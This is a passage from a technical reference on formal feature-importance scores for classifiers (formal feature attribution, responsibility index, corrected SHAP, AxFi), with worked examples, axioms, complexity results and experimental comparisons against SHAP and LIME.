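The weighted scores always add up to 1. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the weighted and unweighted scores were almost identical apart from their scale, but they can differ in other ways. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender that approves anyone over 20 who wants the loan for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. A 30-year-old who meets all three conditions has three abductive explanations: {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Every feature is in exactly one of them, so FFA gives each of the four features 1/3. The weighted version gives 1/3 each to credit score and bank balance, and 1/6 each to age and purpose.

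*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026), which applies FFA to simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols, calls FFA an "unbiased" measure of influence. The loan example suggests that this is too strong, because counting every explanation equally is itself a choice. Biradar and colleagues argue that the credit score is more relevant than age because it guarantees approval on its own.

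### The cost of counting

A feature is relevant exactly when its FFA is above zero, so computing FFA is at least as hard as deciding relevance. Yu and colleagues conclude that computing FFA is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for rules like "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)". Problems in Σ₂ᵖ involve deciding whether something exists that passes a test in every possible case, and researchers believe the hardest of them are harder than any problem in NP.

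In practice, Yu and colleagues list as many explanations as time allows. They use the hitting-set loop described earlier, but have it search for contrastive explanations. The program proposes a minimal set of features that shares at least one feature with every abductive explanation found so far. If changing the features in this set can alter the prediction, the set is a contrastive explanation. Otherwise, the features outside the set guarantee the prediction, so they contain a new abductive explanation. Yu and colleagues need abductive explanations, but they search for contrastive ones because a search for one kind finds many of the other kind early on.

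Yu and colleagues tested the approximation on images reduced to 100 pixels, for which they could also compute the exact ranking. The models used 25 trees of depth three per class and classified handwritten digits or chest X-rays. Agreement between the approximate and exact rankings was measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Average tau on the three datasets was between 0.49 and 0.58 after 10 seconds, and between 0.80 and 0.92 after 20 minutes. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the approximation converges this quickly in general. The explanations found first are not a random sample, so the usual error bounds for sampling do not apply. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) develops this kind of approximation further.

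The exact calculation is easy for some models. Yu and colleagues computed exact scores in under a second per instance for logistic regression, where increasing a given feature can move the output in only one direction.

### Axioms and the responsibility index

Biradar and colleagues independently developed similar scores at the same time, starting from measures of voting power. In a voting game, a minimal winning coalition is a group of voters that can pass a proposal but could not do so if any one member left. An abductive explanation is likewise a set of features that guarantees a prediction but would not do so if any one feature were removed.

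Their Holler-Packel index is the number of abductive explanations that contain a feature, and their Deegan-Packel index is the sum of 1/|*X*| over those explanations. Dividing either by the total number of explanations gives FFA or weighted FFA, so the rankings for any one instance are the same. Their third score, the responsibility index, looks only at the smallest explanation that contains the feature:

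$$\rho_i=\max_{X\in\mathcal A,\; i\in X}\frac{1}{|X|}$$

The responsibility index is 0 if no explanation contains the feature. For the loan applicant, the credit score and bank balance get 1, and age and purpose get 1/2. For the man in the income example, education, working hours and marital status all get 1/2, even though education is in both explanations and the other two are in only one each. FFA does the opposite, giving the features different scores in the income example but not in the loan example.

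Biradar and colleagues show that each index is the only one with a certain set of properties. For the two counting indices, three of the four properties are the same:

- Minimal monotonicity: if a feature's explanations in one case include all its explanations in another, its score in the first case is at least as high. If the explanations are the same, so is the score.
- Symmetry: renumbering the features does not affect their scores.
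- Null feature: a feature that is in no abductive explanation gets 0.

The fourth property fixes the sum of the scores. If the scores must add up to the total size of all the explanations, only the Holler-Packel index qualifies, and if they must add up to the number of explanations, only the Deegan-Packel index does. The choice between the two indices depends only on the required total, and it is hard to see why a reader should prefer one total to the other. The responsibility index has different properties, one of which is that merging several relevant features never gives the merged feature more than the sum of their separate scores. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) had already characterised the Holler-Packel index in a similar way for any rule under which adding members to a set never makes it fail.

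Biradar and colleagues also prove that no score can have the three listed properties and always add up to 1. A short argument, written for this reference, shows why. Suppose one model outputs x₁, another outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and the instance is (1, 1). In the first model, {x₁} is the only abductive explanation, so x₁ must get a score of 1. In the second, {x₁} and {x₂} are both explanations, so by symmetry each feature must get 1/2. But in both models {x₁} is the only explanation that contains x₁, so minimal monotonicity requires x₁ to have the same score in both.

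The same two models show that FFA itself lacks minimal monotonicity, because it gives x₁ a score of 1 in one and 1/2 in the other. Biradar and colleagues say their Holler-Packel index corresponds exactly to FFA. The two do rank features identically within an instance, but the uniqueness theorem for the index applies only to the unnormalised count.

### Corrected SHAP scores

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* keeps the Shapley value and changes the characteristic function. The new function assigns 1 to a sufficient set of features and 0 to any other set. The resulting scores, which the paper calls corrected SHAP scores, follow the approach that Shapley and Martin Shubik used in 1954 to measure the power of voters.

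Suppose we fix the features at the instance's values one at a time, in random order, until the prediction is certain. A feature's corrected score is the probability that it is the last one fixed. The scores add up to 1. They are never negative, because fixing more features cannot make a certain prediction uncertain.

In the income example, the prediction becomes certain once education and at least one of the other two relevant features are fixed. Education completes the guarantee whenever it is fixed second or third of the three, so its score is 2/3. Working hours complete it only when education is fixed first and working hours second, so their score is 1/6, and the same is true of marital status. For the loan applicant, credit score and bank balance each get 5/12, while age and purpose each get 1/12.

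This characteristic function is designed to have the strong value independence described earlier and to give 0 to all irrelevant features and no others. It is also designed to work when the classes are names instead of numbers, a property the paper calls numerical neutrality.

The ordinary SHAP game on the prediction indicator also has strong value independence and numerical neutrality, but it can give irrelevant features non-zero scores. The corrected game differs from it only by a threshold. If *g* is the prediction indicator, the two characteristic functions are

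$$v_s(S)=\mathbf{E}\bigl[g(x)\mid x_i=a_i \text{ for all } i\in S\bigr],\qquad v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } v_s(S)=1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This works for discrete features if every input is possible. The expected indicator is then 1 only if every remaining input keeps the prediction, which is the definition of a sufficient set. With continuous features, the two conditions can differ. If a feature is uniform between 0 and 1 and the prediction is different only at exactly 0.3, the expected indicator is 1 with nothing fixed, although the prediction is not guaranteed.

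For the lending rule and the applicant at (1, 1), fixing x₂ first lowers the expected indicator from 3/4 to 1/2. The threshold sets both values to 0, so the drop disappears. The score for x₁ rises from 3/8 to 1, and the score for x₂ rises from −1/8 to 0.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* also proves that the scores stay the same if a set is instead worth 1 when changing its features can alter the prediction. The proof reverses the order in which features are added. If fixing feature *i* after the set *S* completes the guarantee, then freeing all the features outside *S* and *i* cannot change the prediction, but freeing *i* as well can. A random order and its reverse are equally likely, so the two probabilities are equal. Scores that count explanations lack this property, because the share of abductive explanations that contain a feature usually differs from the share of contrastive ones.

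### Estimating the corrected scores

Exact corrected scores are easy to compute if the model is given as a complete table of inputs and outputs. The calculation is NP-hard for the circuits discussed earlier. Létoffé and colleagues report that nobody has yet found a polynomial-time method for trained models in general, and they recommend estimating the scores by sampling.

*The Explanation Game* describes how to estimate the scores by sampling. The program draws random orders of the features and records which feature completes the guarantee in each. It calculates how many orders to draw from the permitted error and the permitted probability of exceeding that error. An irrelevant feature never completes a guarantee, so its estimated score is exactly 0 however few orders the program draws. A relevant feature may also get 0 if it doesn't complete the guarantee in any of the sampled orders.

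Each order requires repeated tests for sufficiency, which are slow for large models. The paper therefore checks only the inputs in a sample, such as the training data, instead of every possible input. A set of features then passes if every row that matches the instance on those features has the same prediction. With *m* features and *n* rows, this takes time proportional to at most *mn*.

However, the guarantee no longer covers the model. In the lending example, suppose the sample has no applicant who has debts and lacks a steady income. The rule then approves every row, so the prediction appears certain even with no features fixed, and every feature scores 0. In a dataset with many features, a set of features can also pass as an explanation merely because no other row matches the instance on those features. *The Explanation Game* acknowledges that explanations from a sample may not fully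 reflect those of the model. A score of 0 from this method therefore does not prove that a feature is irrelevant to the model.

### Lower thresholds

The corrected game gives no credit to a set that almost guarantees the prediction. One alternative is to accept any set that keeps the prediction with at least a chosen probability *t*. A minimal such set is called a probabilistic abductive explanation. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) studies how to find these explanations, and Biradar and colleagues say their advantage is that they are smaller, though less precise.

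We could define a score in the same way, by making a set worth 1 when its expected indicator is at least *t*, and 0 otherwise. Setting *t* to 1 gives the corrected SHAP score, but a lower value can bring back the problem that score solved. For the applicant at (1, 1) and a threshold of 0.7, the empty set is worth 1 because its expected indicator is 0.75, while {x₂} is worth 0 because its expected indicator is 0.5. Fixing the applicant's debts first therefore lowers the worth from 1 to 0, and fixing the income afterwards restores it. The Shapley values are 1/2 for x₁ and −1/2 for x₂, so the irrelevant feature again has a non-zero score, equal in absolute value to the relevant feature's.

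This happens because a guarantee survives when we fix more features, but a high probability may not.

### AxFi scores

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, give partial credit differently. They point out that two sets of features may both fail to guarantee a prediction even though one excludes many more adversarial examples than the other. Their AxFi score counts only minimal adversarial examples. Each minimal example changes exactly the features in one contrastive explanation, so fixing any one of those features excludes the example.

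Let *Y*₁, …, *Yₙ* be the contrastive explanations of an instance, and let *wⱼ* be the number of minimal adversarial examples that change exactly the features in *Yⱼ*. The worth of a set *S* is the number of minimal adversarial examples it excludes, divided by *n*:

$$v_r(S)=\frac1n\sum_{j:\,S\cap Y_j\neq\emptyset} w_j$$

The Shapley values of this game have a simple form. By additivity, we can treat each contrastive explanation separately. The first of its features to arrive excludes all its adversarial examples, and each feature is equally likely to be first. Hence

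$$\text{AxFi}_i=\frac1n\sum_{j:\,i\in Y_j}\frac{w_j}{|Y_j|}$$

A second version uses the Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, which weights all sets equally. A feature in *Yⱼ* gets credit only if a random set contains none of the other features in *Yⱼ*, so 2^(|*Yⱼ*| − 1) replaces |*Yⱼ*| in the formula. The two versions give the same weights for explanations with one or two features. For an explanation with ten features, the Shapley version gives each feature 1/10 of the weight and the Banzhaf version gives it 1/512.

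AxFi scores are never negative because fixing a feature can exclude adversarial examples but cannot add any. The ordinary SHAP game also depends on the other inputs that fixing a feature excludes. In the lending example, fixing x₂ = 1 leaves the single adversarial example (0, 1) possible, so x₂ gets no credit under AxFi. But it also excludes two of the three approved inputs, which raises the share of remaining inputs that are adversarial from 1/4 to 1/2 and gives x₂ a negative SHAP score.

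A decision tree has few enough contrastive explanations that AxFi scores can be computed in polynomial time. Abductive explanations can be far more numerous, as Huang and colleagues show with a tree built from groups of three binary features. In each group, either one particular feature alone or the other two together guarantee that the group cannot change the prediction. With ten groups, the tree has 30 features and 20 contrastive explanations, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 abductive ones.

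This shows that listing the abductive explanations can take exponential time, but it does not prove that FFA is hard to compute for this tree. Every abductive explanation includes either the first feature or the other two from each group, and the choices in different groups are independent, so every feature has an FFA of exactly 1/2. AxFi gives the first feature of each group twice the score of each of the other two, because the first feature is in two contrastive explanations and the others are in one each. The responsibility index has been proven hard to compute, because it requires a smallest abductive explanation, and finding one is NP-hard even for decision trees.

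AxFi took about a quarter to a third as long as weighted FFA on the decision trees that Huang and colleagues trained for classification. This advantage disappears when a model's adversarial examples are hard to count. For logistic regression, AxFi took five to six times as long as weighted FFA, even though the researchers estimated each weight from 5,000 sampled inputs instead of counting exactly.

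### Numbers and proportions of adversarial examples

Huang and colleagues define the weight of a contrastive explanation as the number of adversarial inputs that differ from the instance only on that explanation's features. Their program instead uses the proportion of adversarial inputs among all inputs that differ only on those features, which can produce a different ranking.

In an example from Huang and colleagues, the contrastive explanations are {1}, with one adversarial example, and {2, 3}, with five. The abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The AxFi score is 1/2 for feature 1 and 5/4 for feature 2, so feature 1 ranks lower even though changing it alone can change the prediction and it is in every abductive explanation.

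A model constructed for this reference fits these numbers. Features 1 and 2 have two possible values each, and feature 3 has six. The prediction changes if feature 1 changes or if features 2 and 3 both do. The explanation {2, 3} has more adversarial examples than {1} only because feature 3 has more values. The proportions are 1/2 for {1} and 5/12 for {2, 3}, which give AxFi scores of 1/4 for feature 1 and 5/48 for feature 2, so feature 1 now ranks first. It also ranks first by the ordinary SHAP scores of the prediction indicator, which are 31/72 for feature 1 and 10/72 for each of the others if all inputs are equally likely.

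When every feature is binary, each contrastive explanation has exactly one minimal adversarial example. All the weights in the formula are then 1, so AxFi becomes a Deegan-Packel index for contrastive explanations and doesn't reflect how many inputs change the prediction. That number, which motivated the score, affects it only when some features have more than two values or when one uses proportions.

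### The scores on a single instance

Huang and colleagues illustrate AxFi with a model in which x₁ and x₃ can be 0, 1 or 2 and x₂ can be 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 for the instance (2, 1, 2). The output stays at 1 if at most one feature changes and becomes 0 if two or three change, except that (0, 0, 2) also gives 1.

Fixing any two features guarantees the output, and changing any two can alter it. The sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are therefore both the abductive and the contrastive explanations. As contrastive explanations, they have 1, 4 and 2 minimal adversarial examples, respectively. Huang and colleagues published the first AxFi row in the table of scores. The other rows were calculated for this reference, and the SHAP scores assume that all inputs are equally likely.

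| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal feature attribution | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Weighted formal feature attribution | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Responsibility index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Corrected SHAP score | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| AxFi, by number | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| AxFi, by proportion | 11/108 | 9/108 | 14/108 |
| Ordinary SHAP score | 7/36 | 5/36 | 10/36 |

The first four scores depend only on which sets of features are sufficient, and the three features are interchangeable in those sets. AxFi and ordinary SHAP both rank x₃ first, x₁ second and x₂ last. Fixing x₃ alone excludes six of the seven minimal adversarial examples, compared with five for x₁ and three for x₂. The expected output is also highest with x₃ fixed, at 5/6, followed by 2/3 with x₁ fixed, 5/9 with x₂ fixed and 7/18 with nothing fixed.

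Here the criticised score keeps a distinction that its correction removes. Lowering the threshold *t* shows this distinction. Every set of two or three features qualifies at any threshold, so lowering *t* can only change whether smaller sets qualify.

| Threshold | Smaller sets that qualify | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7/18 | All, including the empty set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 7/18, up to 5/9 | {1}, {2} and {3} | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
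| Above 5/9, up to 2/3 | {1} and {3} | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Above 2/3, up to 5/6 | {3} | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Above 5/6, up to 1 | None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If we average the rows, weighting each by the length of its range, we get 7/36, 5/36 and 10/36, which are the ordinary SHAP scores. This holds for every model. The expected indicator of a set equals the share of thresholds between 0 and 1 that the set passes, and the Shapley value is linear in the worths. So if φᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the score of feature *i* at threshold *t*, its SHAP score for the prediction indicator is

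$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 \phi_i^{(t)}\,dt$$

The corrected score is the value at *t* = 1 alone, whereas ordinary SHAP averages over all thresholds. The lower thresholds separate the three features here but give the irrelevant feature a negative score in the lending example. Both effects come from the same information about sets that fall short of a guarantee. Averaging loses some of that information because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

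### When formal scores rank features differently

The formal scores can also rank the same features in opposite orders. Another model constructed for this reference has four binary features, with all inputs equally likely. It outputs 1 if x₁ = 1, or if x₂ = 1 and at least one of x₃ and x₄ is 1. For the instance (1, 1, 1, 1), the abductive explanations are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, and the contrastive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}.

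| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ and x₄, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal feature attribution | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Weighted formal feature attribution | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Responsibility index | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Corrected SHAP score | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| AxFi, by number | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Ordinary SHAP score | 0.151 | 0.109 | 0.026 |

FFA ranks x₂ first, weighted FFA ties it with x₁, and the other scores rank x₁ first. A feature scores higher under FFA when it can combine with many alternative features to form an explanation. Here x₂ forms one explanation with x₃ and another with x₄, while x₁ is an explanation on its own and so appears in only one. If x₂ could also form an explanation with a fifth feature, weighted FFA would rank it first too, with 3/8 against 1/4 for x₁.

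The case for x₁ is strong in this example because x₁ alone guarantees the output, and every contrastive explanation that contains x₂ also contains x₁, so no minimal change can use x₂ without x₁. Huang and colleagues require that if every contrastive explanation containing one feature also contains another, the second feature should score at least as high as the first. AxFi meets this requirement, but FFA does not. When the same requirement is applied to abductive explanations, FFA meets it, but AxFi fails it in the case with one and five adversarial examples.

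The corrected SHAP score meets both requirements. Suppose every contrastive explanation containing feature *i* also contains feature *j*, and that fixing *i* completes a guarantee. Before *i* is fixed, the contrastive explanations not yet covered all contain *i*, so they all contain *j*. Feature *j* is therefore not yet fixed, and fixing it instead of *i* would also complete the guarantee. So swapping the two features turns every order in which *i* is decisive into one in which *j* is decisive. A similar swap works for abductive explanations.

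A SHAP ranking that differs from one formal ranking may therefore match another. In the last table, ordinary SHAP ranks the four features in the same order as the corrected score, but FFA ranks a different feature first.

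## Comparing the rankings on trained models

On a trained model, two importance scores rarely rank all the features in the same order, so researchers measure how similar the rankings are. Most of the experiments below use rank-biased overlap, a similarity measure from 0 to 1 that gives the most weight to the top places. Whether an overlap of 0.4 is poor depends on the overlap two unrelated rankings would have, which varies with the number of features.

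### How rank-biased overlap works

Let *A_d* be the set of features in the first *d* places of one ranking, and *B_d* the same set for the other. Down to a depth of *D* places, the overlap is

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{D}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$

The fraction is the share of features that the two top-*d* lists have in common. The persistence *p* controls how quickly the weights fall. Marques-Silva's group uses *p* = 0.5 and *D* = 5, so the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. They add up to 31/32, so two identical rankings score 0.97. With four features, the sum stops at the fourth place and the maximum is 0.94.

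Now suppose that two rankings of *m* features are unrelated. Each feature in one top-*d* list has a probability of *d*/*m* of being in the other, so the lists share *d*²/*m* features on average. With *p* = 0.5 and *D* = 5, the average overlap, or chance level, is

$$(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{D}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{d}{m}\approx\frac{1.78}{m}$$

This is 0.30 for six features but only 0.03 for 57.

First place carries half the weight in the overlap. Two rankings with the same first feature therefore have an overlap of at least 0.69, even if their top fives share nothing else, while rankings with different first features have at most 0.47. Two rankings with the same top five in reverse order have an overlap of 0.12, so a low overlap does not prove that two methods select different features.

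### Ordinary and corrected SHAP scores

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé compared the SHAP tool with nuSHAP, their program for estimating corrected SHAP scores. They recorded the inputs that the SHAP tool sampled for each instance, and nuSHAP tested sufficiency on the same inputs. They used 50 random test instances from each of ten tabular datasets and 20 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

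A later summary by Létoffé and colleagues matches each dataset to its model. The chance levels in the table were calculated for this reference.

| Dataset | Model | Features | Chance level | Mean overlap, signed SHAP scores | Mean overlap, absolute SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
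| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| connect-4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| spectf | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
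| MNIST | Convolutional neural network | 784 | 0.002 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The researchers' conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of scores fits MNIST and nearly fits coil2000, but it does not fit the other datasets. The overlap is about 13 times the chance level on spambase and more than four times the chance level on connect-4 and spectf. On iris, a mean of 0.84 is possible only if the two methods agree on the top feature in about 80% of instances.

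Two methods can easily beat chance, though. If one feature matters for most of a model's predictions, both may rank it first without agreeing on anything specific to the instance. The agreement is also far from complete. Any instance where the methods share a first feature has an overlap of at least 0.69, so they can share one in at most about 30% of instances on connect-4 and spectf.

The overlap cannot reach 1 with the settings Marques-Silva and his co-authors use, though they find it surprising that it never does. The highest overlaps on iris, corral and mux6 equal the maximum possible, so at least one instance in each of these datasets has the same top features in the same order under both methods.

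Corrected scores are 0 for every irrelevant feature, so nuSHAP may give non-zero scores to fewer than five features. The remaining places in its top five then depend on how the program orders tied features, which *The Explanation Game* does not state. The chance level still holds if that order is unrelated to the other ranking. But if both programs list tied features by number, the overlap can rise without any agreement. This could affect the boosted trees, since a tree model may ignore many features and so produce ties in the SHAP scores too. Ties are a less likely explanation for spambase, because a nearest-neighbour model uses every feature to measure distance, so exact ties between SHAP scores should be rare.

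A low overlap can come from the different definitions of the scores, estimation errors in either program, or a sample that makes a set look sufficient when it is not. The corral and mux6 results come closest to isolating the effect of the definitions. Both datasets have 64 possible inputs, and nuSHAP used an average of almost 64 samples, so its tests of sufficiency covered nearly every input. The researchers also used a version of the SHAP tool that goes through all sets of features instead of sampling them. The mean overlaps of 0.50 and 0.69, based on absolute scores, suggest that changing the definition alone changes the top of the ranking in many instances.

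The MNIST result is the hardest to interpret. The researchers set nuSHAP to estimate each score to within 0.0015, with a probability of 98.5%. Corrected scores add up to 1, so the average over 784 pixels is 0.0013, which is smaller than that margin of error, and the order of all but the highest-scoring pixels may be noise. The measure also ignores how close the chosen pixels are to each other, so two methods that choose neighbouring pixels on the same pen stroke get an overlap of 0.

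### Two formal scores compared with SHAP

A low overlap with one formal score would be stronger evidence against SHAP if the formal scores agreed with one another. Huang and colleagues tested whether they do by computing two kinds. AxFi scores measure how well fixing a feature excludes adversarial examples, while weighted formal feature attribution counts abductive explanations and gives small ones more weight. They used 50 test instances from each of ten datasets and the same overlap settings. The table shows the mean overlaps for the Shapley version of AxFi, using the absolute values of SHAP scores.

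| Dataset | Model | AxFi and weighted attribution | AxFi and SHAP | Weighted attribution and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| COMPAS | Decision tree | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Recidivism | Decision tree | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Auto-MPG | Regression tree | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Boston House Prices | Regression tree | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | Boosted trees | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
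| Vehicle | Boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Wine | Boosted trees | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Openstack | Logistic regression | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Qt | Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

On Vehicle, SHAP is closer to each formal score than the two formal scores are to each other. On Auto-MPG, weighted attribution agrees better with SHAP than with AxFi, and on COMPAS it agrees with both about equally. On most of the other datasets, the formal scores are closer to each other than to SHAP. The Shapley and Banzhaf versions of AxFi almost always have the same top features. Their mean overlap is at least 0.95 on every dataset except Vehicle, where it is 0.83.

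The clearest case against SHAP comes from Openstack and Qt, two datasets for predicting whether a change to a program will introduce a defect. On these datasets, the formal scores agree well with each other but hardly at all with SHAP. If the datasets have 13 and 16 features here, as they do in other experiments, the chance levels would be 0.14 and 0.11. Most of the overlaps with SHAP are about the same as these levels, and one is lower.

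Ranking features by signed instead of absolute SHAP scores also reduces the overlap with AxFi, from 0.59 to 0.26 on COMPAS and from 0.64 to 0.31 on Diabetes. One likely reason is that SHAP scores may explain the output for a fixed class. When the model predicts the other class, the features that support the prediction have negative scores, so a signed ranking puts them last.

Huang and colleagues also examined one person from the Recidivism data, which describes released prisoners using 15 features. The Banzhaf version of AxFi, weighted attribution and absolute SHAP scores all have the same top four features, though not in the same order: age, prison violations, prior convictions and whether the crime was against property. Rank-biased overlap can be misleading here, since two rankings with the same top four can score as low as 0.17.

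Further down the rankings, SHAP gives almost no weight to being married or to whether the crime was against a person, although both features have clearly non-zero formal scores. The formal scores also differ from each other there, since weighted attribution ranks months served above being married and AxFi ranks it below.

### Formal feature attribution, SHAP and LIME

Yu and colleagues compared formal feature attribution with SHAP and with LIME, a tool that fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs around the instance being explained. Ignatiev, a co-author, also helped develop abductive explanations. The researchers trained boosted trees on 11 tabular datasets, explained every test instance, and ranked features by the absolute values of their SHAP and LIME scores.

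Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of features and averages 0 for unrelated orders. Mean tau for the 11 datasets ranged from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP and from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME, with overall averages of 0.02 and 0.00. This is stronger evidence of disagreement than the nuSHAP results, because over the full ranking SHAP does no better on average than a random order.

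However, tau gives the bottom of a ranking as much weight as the top, and all irrelevant features tie at 0 under formal feature attribution. Two methods could agree on the first few features and still have a tau near zero. Yu and colleagues also report rank-biased overlaps of 0.44 to 0.67 for SHAP, but how much agreement these figures indicate depends on the persistence and the depth. If every depth counted equally, two random orders of 12 features would have an overlap of 0.54 on average.

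Their error measure adds up the absolute differences between each feature's two scores, after rescaling SHAP and LIME to lie between 0 and 1. It ranged from 1.40 to 4.76 for SHAP and from 1.39 to 5.13 for LIME. The error reflects differences in scale as well as differences in order. In the earlier income example, formal feature attribution is 1 for education and 1/2 each for working hours and marital status. The corrected SHAP scores, rescaled so that the largest is 1, are 1, 1/4 and 1/4. The error is 1/2, although the two scores rank the features identically.

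In that example, Yu and colleagues found that SHAP and LIME both gave weight to the person's family relationship, which is irrelevant, and did not show education as the most important feature. In another case, a model trained on the COMPAS data predicted that a defendant would reoffend within two years. The feature "Asian", which was 0 for this defendant, ranked first under formal feature attribution and LIME but had very little weight under SHAP.

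The definitions can explain such a gap, because only the SHAP score depends on how common each value is. If few people in the data are Asian, learning that this defendant is not Asian barely changes the expected output.

SHAP did better on images. On the 100-pixel digits and X-rays described earlier, tau was between 0.24 and 0.48 for SHAP and between −0.33 and −0.02 for LIME. On full images of 784 pixels, Yu and colleagues could not list all the explanations, so they used the ones found in two hours as the reference. Tau was then between 0.24 and 0.42 for SHAP and between −0.80 and −0.66 for LIME.

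Some of SHAP's agreement on the full images may come from pixels that the model never uses. Twenty-five trees of depth three can test at most 175 different pixels per class, so a two-class model uses fewer than half of the 784 pixels. Exact SHAP scores for independent features and formal feature attribution both give the unused pixels 0. Separating these pixels from the rest is easier than ordering the pixels that matter.

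### Errors of the SHAP tool

All these experiments used the SHAP tool, so its estimation errors may explain part of the disagreement. Huang and Marques-Silva measured these errors on the six small circuits whose exact scores they compared with relevance. They gave the tool data sampled uniformly from each circuit, so that it used the same assumptions about the inputs as the exact calculation.

The tool ranked the features in the same order as the exact scores in only 113 of 3,200 instances (3.5%). The last column below shows how often the exact scores had a reversal.

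| Circuit | Features | Instances where the tool gives the exact order | Instances where the exact scores have a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 0% | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 6 | 78% | 59.4% |
| 3of9 | 9 | 12% | 56.6% |
| xd6 | 9 | 0% | 56.3% |
| mof3710 | 10 | 0% | 3.1% |
| par5+5 | 10 | 0% | 32.3% |

On mux6, the tool usually reproduces the exact order, but that order often conflicts with relevance, so a better estimate would not help much. On mof3710, the exact scores rarely conflict with relevance, but the tool never reproduces their order. The two columns measure different things, because any misplaced pair makes the tool's order differ from the exact one, while a reversal must involve one relevant and one irrelevant feature.

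The 3.5% figure also understates how well the tool does. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a random order would get about half of them wrong. On mof3710, most instances have between 9 and 12 wrong pairs. Across all six circuits, the tool orders more pairs correctly than incorrectly in over 99% of instances.

Ties may account for many of the errors. In the xd6 instance discussed earlier, a simple rule that reproduces the ranking gives six features the same score and two others a different shared score, so 16 of the 36 pairs are tied. Small random errors in the estimates would put tied features in an arbitrary order. If the count treats one order of each tied pair as correct, about eight pairs would be counted as wrong on average, even if the tool made no other mistakes.

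There is less evidence from researchers outside this group. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) compares SHAP with a responsibility score based on causality and describes the two as "somewhat correlated", though derived from different principles. This verdict is milder than the one on nuSHAP, but it concerns a different score.

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) tests the SHAP tool more directly. The study shares no authors with the experiments above, though Kar and Lorini work at the same institute in Toulouse as Létoffé. The researchers trained networks on MNIST whose units send all-or-nothing pulses and whose connections have only two or three possible weights. Many pixels had a weight of zero to every unit in the hidden layer, so they could not affect the output. The researchers then took the pixels with absolute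 SHAP scores above a threshold and counted how many of them had no effect.

| Samples used by the SHAP tool | Mean computation time | Selected pixels that cannot affect the output |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 seconds | 57% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 seconds | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 seconds | 37% |

If the pixels are independent, the exact SHAP score of a disconnected pixel is 0 by the dummy axiom. In that case, the non-zero scores are errors of the tool, which is consistent with the percentage falling as the sample grows. With a million samples, more than a third of the selected pixels still had no effect on the output. A higher threshold would probably remove many of them, and the percentages do not show whether disconnected pixels reach the top of the ranking. But connected pixels can also be irrelevant to a particular prediction, so the share of irrelevant pixels could be even higher.

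### How far formal explanations reach for neural networks

Kar and colleagues also timed the search for abductive explanations, which never contain a disconnected pixel. For networks with 8 to 32 hidden units that distinguish three digits, their faster method took 192 to 491 seconds to find one explanation, and the average explanation contained 98 to 214 of the 784 pixels. For networks that recognise all ten digits, the search took 16 minutes to an hour, and the average explanation contained 280 to 437 pixels.

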